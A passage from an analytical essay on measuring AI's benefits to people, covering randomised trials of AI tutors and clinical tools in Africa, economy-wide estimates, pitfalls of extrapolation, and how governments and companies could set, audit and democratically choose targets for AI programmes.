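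Pupils in the control group got no extra lessons, so the programme's effect combines the chatbot with up to 18 hours of supervised English practice. The trial is good evidence that a government should prefer the programme to doing nothing, but to learn what the AI added, researchers would need a third group who spent the same hours with the same teachers doing ordinary exercises.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) comes closer to isolating the AI's contribution, because teachers used the AI in normal lessons. Google and its partner Fab AI enrolled 1,763 pupils from 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone and randomly chose half of 48 maths classes. Teachers in the chosen classes were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes. Google was testing its own product,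 but it registered the design beforehand, which limits its room to choose a flattering analysis.

In both countries the tool came with a structure that discouraged pupils from copying answers. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, instead tested an ordinary ChatGPT account with American undergraduates. The 211 students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and about half were banned from using AI. In a test without AI straight afterwards, those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. About 9% of the AI users mostly had ChatGPT write for them. Their essays got better marks on the day, but a week later the advantage had gone. Since students chose how to use the tool, the trial can't show that letting it write caused them to learn less.

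Other trials have found harm. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test taken without AI. De Simone and colleagues mention a Turkish study in which AI could set pupils back if they relied on it too heavily. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains, but the AI was designed by teachers. A company that offers a general chatbot shouldn't rely on such results, because its users may have nothing to stop them from copying the answer.

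### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, the tool Njeri used, in two large studies. The tool runs in the background and uses GPT-4o to check the notes as a clinician types. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who can still overrule it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers worked for Penda Health, Nairobi County and OpenAI.

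*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But patients were unevenly split between the groups at some clinics. One clinic had more than twice as many patients in the AI group, and another had more than six times as many in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the tool, but its interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

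The tool did improve the notes. Reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate, as in the earlier study. The tool cost about 4 cents a patient, not counting staff and software, and cut spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents. Better notes may eventually lead to better health, but they come one link earlier in the results chain and don't prove that patients benefited.

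Agweyu and colleagues suggest several reasons why the effect on patients was small. Patients' health depends on much besides clinic care, and Penda's standards were already fairly high, with regular audits of its clinicians' work. Serious outcomes were also rare, with 27 hospital admissions and six deaths in the whole trial. Detecting a modest change in those would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Researchers therefore tend to measure more common outcomes, and the ones people care about most may go unmeasured.

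### Which AI the trials describe

| Trial | Model | What the control group had | How long researchers followed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owners, Kenya | GPT-4 | Written business guides | Two months |
| English pupils, Nigeria | GPT-4, through Copilot | Ordinary classes only | To the end of the six-week programme |
| Patients, Nairobi (2026 trial) | GPT-4o | The same clinics and records, without AI | 14 days |
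| Maths pupils, Sierra Leone | Gemini, in late 2025 | Classes not assigned to Gemini | Eight weeks |
| Undergraduates, United States | GPT-4o | Web pages and readings, with AI forbidden | One week |

Most of these models are at least two generations old. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. A defender of AI can fairly say that a disappointing trial of GPT-4o doesn't show what a current model would do.

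The strength of this defence depends on why the tool disappointed. In Nairobi, experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. In the Kenyan business study, weaker owners received much the same advice as stronger ones. A more knowledgeable model wouldn't necessarily fix either problem, although one that asked better questions before advising might help the weaker owners.

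*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes quick, small trials that schools can repeat as a product changes, and tests this approach with an AI tutor for science pupils in England. Repeating the trials would keep the evidence current, but small trials detect only large effects. They are worst at detecting harm to a minority, because that requires enough people in each group.

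### Effects that trials miss

A trial compares people who have a tool with people who don't, so it measures the tool's effect accurately only if the tool doesn't affect the second group. Suppose ten kiosks on a street each earn $100 a week. Five owners get an AI adviser and win customers from the other five, so they earn $115 and their neighbours earn $85. A researcher would measure a gain of $30 for each owner with the adviser, although the street's total earnings haven't changed. If all ten owners had the adviser, the gain might vanish.

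Otis and colleagues checked for such effects and concluded that they didn't explain the Kenyan results. But the assistant could affect prices if every shop in the country used it. Profits also don't measure the effect on customers. When weaker owners cut their prices, some of the money they lost went to customers, who paid less for milk or vegetables.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by randomly assigning whole areas to treatment. Dennis Egger, Edward Miguel and colleagues did this with cash grants in rural Kenya, varying how many villages in each area received them. In 2022 they reported that each dollar granted raised local economic activity by about $2.50, and that households that received nothing also became better off. A trial that used those households as its control group would have understated the benefit. Researchers cannot randomize in this way for wages that depend on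 a national or world market.

AI's effects on public services and on who holds power are harder still to measure. A health ministry won't close clinics because of a three-month trial, but it might if every citizen had an AI adviser. Researchers can randomise who uses a model, but not who owns it, or how the owner sets prices and treats suppliers once a whole country depends on it.

Benefits promised for the distant future have no control group, because there is only one humanity. People can test some of the steps toward them, such as whether laboratories with AI find promising drugs faster than similar laboratories without it. But the final benefit is less likely than any single step. If a cure depends on five steps in a row and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that all five succeed is about 33%.

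### Economy-wide estimates

Economists cannot randomly assign access to AI when they want to measure its effects on wages, prices and new businesses. They can instead compare places that AI affected more with places that it affected less. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) does this with registration records for 12.8 million new firms in China. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more new firms formed in areas that already had strong AI skills, and small and first-time founders accounted for all of the increase.

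Other changes at the time make it hard to tell how much of the gain AI caused. China lifted most of its COVID-19 restrictions in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and reopening may have helped technology centres more than other places. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but not remove it. A count of new firms also doesn't show whether their founders earned a living or lost their savings.

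Another approach is to build an estimate from smaller pieces. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy.
2. Using AI would pay in about 23% of those cases.
3. Where people used it, total costs would fall by about 14.4%, a figure he derived from two earlier experiments with workers.

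The product, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, is about 0.66%. Doubling each number would make the gain eight times as large, or 5.3%. Acemoglu expected total output to rise by about 1% over the decade, while Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that world output would rise by 7% over a similar period. Both calculations relied on evidence about early models, and neither shows how the gain would be divided among people. A gain of less than a tenth of a percent a year would be hard to see in national statistics, which governments often revise by more than that.

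Trials can show fairly convincingly that an AI tool helped a few hundred people, while economy-wide studies cover everyone but can't confidently separate AI from other causes. Anyone making a claim about all of humanity needs both, and has to state and defend the assumptions that connect them.

### From a trial to a whole population

Some extrapolations stay close to the trial data. Korom and colleagues estimated that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda. Their trial found one fewer error for every 18 visits, and the clinics handle roughly 400,000 visits a year. The estimate is reasonable because it covers the same clinics and clinicians as the trial and counts errors rather than recoveries.

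Longer ones need more care. Suppose a government has 10 million secondary pupils and wants to know what a programme like the Nigerian one would do for them. The table starts from the trial's effect on English, 0.23 to 0.24 standard deviations, rounded down. About 52% of eligible pupils in the trial schools had signed up. The other figures are invented.

| Step | What the claim assumes | What goes wrong | Average gain left across all pupils |
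|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | | | 0.23 |
| From volunteers to their classmates | Everyone would take part | Only 52% want to | 0.12 |
| From trial schools to all schools | Every school has working computers | Only 30% do, and the trial chose schools that did | 0.036 |
| From a trial to routine delivery | Teachers run the sessions as well without monitors or a helpline | The effect halves | 0.018 |
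| From a test to lasting knowledge | Pupils remember what they learned | Half of the gain fades within a year | 0.009 |

The final figure is 4% of the trial figure. About 1.6 million pupils would gain a little, and 8.4 million, mostly in schools without computers, would gain nothing. In the Nigerian trial, pupils from better-off families and those with better earlier marks benefited more, which suggests a further divide. Even lasting knowledge might not raise incomes as much as expected, because higher scores for every applicant would not create more university places.

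Projecting a short trial's results over a longer period can overstate the gain. De Simone and colleagues found that each session attended added about 0.031 standard deviations, and predicted that a full school year of 72 sessions would add about 2.2, or between 1.2 and 1.6 with less regular attendance. No pupil had attended more than 12 sessions. The highest figure would exceed the well-known estimate of two standard deviations for private human tutoring, which is itself far above what most trials find. Gains could continue at the same rate for a year, but six weeks of data can't establish that.

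Changing the unit can also make a result sound bigger. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* describes the effect there as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning. If Google calculated this by dividing its result by what pupils normally gain in a year, a normal year adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. The claim may be accurate and still depend as much on how little pupils usually learn as on Gemini's effect. The same improvement would equal fewer months of learning in a country where pupils learn faster.

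The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with the better decisions at Penda and then gives the result for patients, which was the trial's main question. Both statements are true, but a minister who read only the headline might expect healthier patients.

These errors can also lead us to underestimate AI's benefits. The same tool might help more in a rural clinic with no quality checks than it did at Penda, and some Nigerian pupils in the control group joined the sessions, which would have made the measured effect too small. To measure the effect in everyday use, a government could introduce a programme in randomly chosen districts first and compare them with the districts still waiting. The comparison would cover ordinary schools, whatever model was then in use, and pupils who never logged in.

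## Setting targets and checking them

A government that had measured an AI programme's effect in ordinary clinics would still have to decide whether the effect was large enough. For that it needs a target, and the target will be more credible if the government sets it before the results come in. The work has nine steps:

1. State what kind of good the programme should bring about, such as longer healthy lives or a real option to see a nurse.
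2. Name the population. If the promise was to everyone, this includes people who will never use the product.
3. Choose indicators as close to people's lives as the budget allows, including at least one that would get worse if the product did harm.
4. Fix the baseline, normally an estimate of what would have happened without the AI, and publish the method for estimating it.
5. Set a floor, a level that every group must reach whatever happens to the average.
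6. Set limits on harm, and name someone who must act as soon as the programme exceeds them.
7. Name the date, and one organisation that answers for each number.
8. Publish the data by group, so that outsiders can repeat the sums, but leave out groups so small that readers could identify individuals.
9. Say what follows a miss.

People who choose indicators before defining the benefit tend to pick numbers that already exist, such as downloads, and then describe the benefit to match.

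### A health service for 100 million people

Suppose a company runs an AI health service in a country of 100 million people, and the health ministry divides the population into five income groups of 20 million. The ministry estimated the service's effect by introducing it first in randomly chosen districts. The estimates are in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or lost years of healthy life, compared with what would have happened without the service.

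| Income group | Users | Coverage | DALYs averted per 1,000 users | DALYs averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 16 million | 80% | 1 | 16,000 |
| Second | 12 million | 60% | 2 | 24,000 |
| Middle | 8 million | 40% | 3 | 24,000 |
| Fourth | 4 million | 20% | 5 | 20,000 |
| Poorest | 2 million | 10% | 6 | 12,000 |
| Everyone | 42 million | 42% | 2.3 | 96,000 |

Poorer users gain more per person, perhaps because they have fewer other ways to get medical advice. But so few of the poorest people use the service that, as a group, they gain less than the richest.

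The company now promises to raise coverage from 42% to 46%, which means 4 million more users. The service would avert another 4,000 DALYs if they all came from the richest group, and another 24,000 if they all came from the poorest. The company would meet its target either way, and richer people are probably cheaper to reach because they already have good phones and fast connections.

A floor requiring at least 30% of every group to be users removes that choice. To meet it, the fourth group needs 2 million more users and the poorest needs 4 million. These 6 million users add 34,000 DALYs, bringing the total to 130,000, if they gain as much as existing users in the same group. They may gain less, since the keenest people tend to sign up first. But even at half the effect, the floor would add 17,000 DALYs, more than four times as many as signing up everyone left in the richest group.

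A target for total DALYs wouldn't ensure that the poorest benefit. The company could add 34,000 by signing up nearly everyone in the middle group and leave coverage among the poorest at 10%.

Reaching a new user in the poorest group improves health more per dollar only if it costs less than six times as much as reaching one in the richest group. If it costs ten times as much, the ministry could still insist on the floor, but it would have to admit that it was giving extra weight to the health of the poor.

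Floors on use also don't protect people who don't use the service. Suppose the ministry closes clinics to pay for it, and non-users in the poorest group lose 1 DALY per 1,000 people as a result. That is 18,000 DALYs among 18 million people, more than the group's users gain, yet the national total is still a gain of 78,000. Meeting the floor would turn the group's net loss into a gain of 22,000, but each remaining non-user would be as badly off as before. The limit on harm should therefore cover non-users separately. It could require that the share of non-users who can see a nurse within a day not fall in any group, and that the ministry stop closing clinics if it does.

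The parties also have to agree on how to treat uncertainty. If the figure of 6 DALYs per 1,000 users had a 95% interval from 2 to 10, the interval for the poorest group's 12,000 DALYs would run from 4,000 to 20,000. The company would want a target to count as met when the central estimate reaches it, while a cautious ministry would want the lower end of the interval to reach it. Either rule can work if the parties choose it before seeing the data.

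A single joint target would let the company and the ministry blame each other, because the company can't build phone masts and the ministry can't improve the model. Instead, the ministry could commit to connecting half of the poorest group by 2029, and the company could commit to getting 60% of those connected to use the service by 2030. If both succeed, 30% of the group will use the service. If only 24% do, comparing each party's result with its own target will show who fell short.

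The agreement could require the company to pay for each user it falls short of the target. Suppose it is 1 million users short in the poorest group and owes the ministry $15 for each, to pay for serving them another way. The company then has a reason to keep trying even when the target is out of reach, because every extra user saves it $15. The payment must be higher than the cost of reaching a user, or the company will save money by missing the target. Payments don't work for harm limits, since a payment in 2031 won't help a child who got dangerous advice in 2028.

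### Targets other people have written

Published goals for AI seldom include this much detail. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) proposes 18 "milestones" in fields such as jobs, schools, medicine and science, with a prize of at least $1 million for each. It gives only a sketch of most of them.

| Milestone | Suggested evidence of success | What a judge would still need |
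|---|---|---|
| Rapid upskilling | Low-paid workers earn at least $15,000 more a year after a short course | A comparison with similar workers who didn't take it |
| Teacher's aide | Hours saved per week and teachers' satisfaction | A level to reach, and any effect on pupils |
| Worldwide tutor for every child | Market success and surveys of users, since the tool should help teachers | The share of children who have it and learn more |
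| Narrow medical AI | Number of patients who benefit | A level to reach, and a way to tell who benefited |
| Breakthrough for the UN's development goals | An important AI-assisted discovery that helps with at least one goal | What counts as important, and as helping |
| Equity-improving AI | Real-world evidence of improvement in some measure of equity | Which measure, and by how much |

The exception is the upskilling prize, which is for three- to six-month courses for full-time American workers who earn $30,000 a year or less. At least half of those who start must finish, at least half of those who finish must earn $15,000 more the following year, and at least 100 people must succeed. The organisers must document trainees' pay before and after the course, and work out what it would cost to train hundreds of thousands of people or more.

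These rules stop an organiser from reporting only its most successful trainees, as Cuéllar and colleagues intended. But a programme could still win if 300 of its 400 trainees gained nothing, and it could choose whom to admit. If it admitted recent graduates in badly paid first jobs, many would soon have earned more without the training. Elsewhere in the paper, Cuéllar and colleagues recommend randomised trials, at least where the stakes are high, so it is odd that they don't require a control group here. They accept that the amounts might have to change outside the United States. A raise of $15,000 is more than the average income per person worldwide, which they put at about $13,000.

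A prize also differs from a target in that nobody is accountable if no one wins. Cuéllar and colleagues think such prizes have a good record. Of the 18 they list, 12 have paid out, after a median of three years, and two closed without a winner. But a prize can pay out without doing much good. Netflix awarded $1 million in 2009 for better film recommendations and never used the complete winning system.

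Unlike most of the milestones, the United Nations' development goals include levels, dates and a named population. The target for deaths in childbirth is a world average of fewer than 70 per 100,000 live births by 2030. The World Health Organization and its partners added a limit of 140 for every country, so meeting the world average isn't enough if giving birth is still very dangerous in some countries. The target for deaths before age five, at most 25 per 1,000 births, already applies to each country.

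National averages can still hide large differences between groups. If a country's five income groups had rates of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45, the average would be 24 and the country would meet the target. The UN therefore also reports many indicators by sex, wealth or place. Its telecommunications agency estimated that 83% of people in cities used the internet in 2024, compared with 48% in the countryside. A company could copy this practice at once. But reporting by group does not set a minimum standard for each group, and governments report their progress in voluntary reviews, with no penalty for missing the goals.

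*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for scoring countries' AI policies on 25 criteria in five categories. The criterion on societal benefit covers whether a policy identifies beneficial uses of AI, offers incentives for them, and provides for measuring AI's effects on society. Evaluators score each of these three parts from 1 (absent) to 5. For measurement, a policy that merely mentions societal impact gets a 2, and only a full framework that covers both good and bad effects gets a 5.

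Under the default weights, measuring societal impact counts for 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the total. A country that went from no measurement to the best possible framework would raise its overall score by about 0.05 points on the five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues tell readers to start with the separate category results, though. Another criterion, measurability, has a larger weight and requires an objective, a baseline, an indicator, a reporting period and a body that collects or publishes the results, which is much of the procedure above.

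The system grades policy texts, not results. A government could score 5 for its measurement framework even if that framework showed AI making poor people worse off. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they haven't yet scored any country's full set of policies. Their most useful idea for judging a company may be that evaluators must fix a cut-off date and list every document before scoring, so that nobody can add a flattering one later. Anyone judging OpenAI would need to do the same, because it has reworded its mission several times.

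### Who chooses the numbers

In the health service, somebody chose 30% rather than 20% or 50%. A company that chooses its own floor will probably choose one it expects to reach. Experts can estimate what a floor would cost, but they have no special authority to say what people are owed. These are reasons to ask the public.

Open consultations are a poor way to involve the public in setting targets. *Lost in Translation (2025)* compares three governments that invited comments on AI policy. Australia received 510, Colombia 73 and the United States 326, or about one for every million Americans. None of the governments advertised widely, and the study concludes that the comments had little effect on policy.

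Citizens' assemblies have a better way of recruiting people. *From Clicks to Consensus (2026)* describes how organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then choose a varied panel from those who agree to take part. The members learn about the subject, discuss it and make recommendations. Some panels have as few as 15 people and meet for a day or two. If organisers drew 15 names at random, there would be a 21% chance that none came from the poorest tenth of the population, so they usually balance the panel by characteristics such as age and income. They can't easily balance it by interest in AI, because people who find the subject boring tend to decline.

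The problem is harder at a global scale. Chad has about 20 million people, so a panel of 100 drawn at random from all of humanity would have only about a one in five chance of including a Chadian. A global panel could make up for this by hearing evidence from groups too small to be likely to get a seat.

How much influence participants have matters as much as how they are sampled. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it uses to train Claude. The exercise had a real effect, but Anthropic decided how large that effect would be. A company that convenes an assembly to set a floor could promise beforehand to adopt the assembly's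 number or explain publicly why it did not.

AI might let more people take part in setting targets. *Habermolt (2026)* presents a platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of people whose views they have been given. Agents can attend every meeting, which most people can't. But if the company whose targets are under discussion also supplied the agents, it would have a role on both sides of the discussion. People without an internet connection would still have no agent.

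Even a perfect sample can't always produce a clear answer. Suppose an assembly has to rank three goals for AI, and its members fall into three equal camps:

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Health | Schooling | Income |
| B | Schooling | Income | Health |
| C | Income | Health | Schooling |

Two-thirds of voters prefer health to schooling, two-thirds prefer schooling to income, and two-thirds prefer income to health. Each option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. If the first vote is between health and schooling, health wins and then loses to income. Starting with schooling against income makes health the final winner instead.

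The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't just a flaw of majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three modest conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
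- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem limits methods that use only rankings, which leaves room for methods that use more information, such as how much each option would improve people's lives. The circle also can't arise when the options lie along one line and each person prefers those closer to their own favourite. Suppose five members want floors of 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%. The middle choice, 30%, beats any other in a head-to-head vote, because at least three of the five prefer it. An assembly will therefore do better at choosing a level for a floor than at ranking health against schooling.

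The assembly could choose ε, the weight on the worse off in Atkinson's formula, in the same way. Few people have an opinion about ε, but most could say whether they prefer Plan D, which enriches the top group at a poorer group's expense, to doing nothing. A few such questions would place each member on a scale of ε values, and the assembly could take the middle one.

Some matters shouldn't depend on a vote. *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) contrasts substantive accounts of the common good, which list what is good, with proceduralist ones, which leave that to a fair process. Berendt sees danger in a fixed list because twentieth-century dictatorships also claimed to serve the common good. But she notes that a fair process needs some fixed content too, such as constitutional clauses that no majority can change. For AI targets, this suggests letting an assembly set the level of a floor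 but not abolish the limit on harm to a minority.

### How targets fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described an example from England. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and some recorded an implausible number of arrivals just under the limit.

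The health company could meet its 30% floor in similar ways. It could count anyone who had ever opened an account, or pay phone companies to create accounts automatically. If the ministry measured income by district, the company could sign up well-off people in poor districts. It could do all of this without making a false statement, but the added DALYs would be far fewer than 34,000.

Audits help catch inflated figures. If the company claims 6 million users in the poorest group, an auditor can phone 400 of them at random. If 100 have never used the service, the true number is probably about 4.5 million, which is coverage of 22.5% rather than 30%. The auditor has to choose the names, because the company can otherwise supply its best customers. Pairing an indicator with a second one that would get worse if the first were gamed also helps. For example, if the company created millions of idle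 accounts, the DALYs averted per 1,000 users would drop sharply.

Easy targets are harder to detect because nobody has to cheat to meet them. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of working-age people were using generative AI by mid-2026, and that the share was rising by about a percentage point a quarter. A pledge to help it reach 20% by the end of the year would probably be met without any new effort. One safeguard is to ask independent forecasters, before anyone announces the target, how likely the world is to reach it anyway. If they say 90%, the target mostly reflects the existing trend. Targets can also be too hard, because a company that expects to miss a target whatever it does has no reason to try.

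Companies can also overstate what their donations achieve. Suppose a company gives $2 million to a charity whose clinics cost $100 million a year and treat 5 million people, then reports that it "supports care for 5 million people". Its donation covers 2% of the budget, enough to treat about 100,000 people, and if another donor would have given the money instead, the company may have added nothing. Berendt points out that the people whom "AI for good" projects aim to help generally don't pay for them, so there is no market price to show what the projects are worth. Evidence of results therefore matters more for charity than for ordinary products.

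A company's gifts can also draw attention away from what it sells. Cuéllar and colleagues want technologists who have prospered to fund their prizes. The prizes might produce an excellent tutor, but a donor whose own chatbot helped children avoid learning would still be responsible for that harm. It is sensible to report grants separately from a product's harms and never use one to offset the other.

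### Questions for outsiders to ask

Berendt proposes "ethics pen-testing" to find such faults before a project starts. The name comes from penetration testing in computer security, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. In ethics pen-testing, people other than the developers, including those the project will affect, would challenge its claim to serve the common good. They would ask what the problem is, who defined it, what role knowledge plays, and what side effects may follow.

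Berendt lists seven versions of "the drug problem", including that people use drugs, that users commit crimes and that users die early. A police force that sees the problem as crime might buy software to predict where to patrol. Researchers in Scotland focused on early deaths and used data to show that people who had just left prison were at high risk of a fatal overdose. They gave out kits with an antidote, and deaths fell.

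The health company has defined the problem as a lack of medical advice, which is what it sells. A patient in the poorest group might say the problem is the price of medicine. If she is right, many users will receive correct advice they can't afford to follow. The company and the ministry wrote the definition together without asking the nurses or the people without phones.

The question about knowledge tests the belief that information is enough to change what people do. Berendt observes that most people addicted to drugs already know that drugs are bad for them. For the health service, an outsider could ask what share of the people it told to go to hospital actually went.

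Side effects can also reinforce themselves. When software sends police to places with many past arrests, they make more arrests there, and the software uses the new data to send them back. The health service could develop a similar loop. About 38% of its users are in the richest group and 5% in the poorest, so if it learns from its users, it will improve fastest on the complaints of the rich and attract more rich users. The 30% floor would raise the poorest group's share to 12.5%, which would weaken the loop but not end it.

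Developers seldom write about these questions. Berendt read 99 contributions to four conferences on AI for good, and nearly all worked with a single statement of the problem. Only one described a process in which several affected groups helped define the technical task, and only one considered how people's reactions might later change the results. She did the reading alone, and some teams may have asked these questions without mentioning it, because many contributions were short texts or slides.

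Security experts agree on when someone has broken into a computer, but in ethics pen-testing people can disagree about whether a health service is broken. A nurse whose clinic has closed may call the service a failure while the company celebrates reaching 48 million users. Berendt has also found that developers can take such criticism as an attack on their good intentions. The nurse's complaint is useful even if the company disagrees with it, because the ministry can write her clinic into next year's limits on harm and check whether it reopens.
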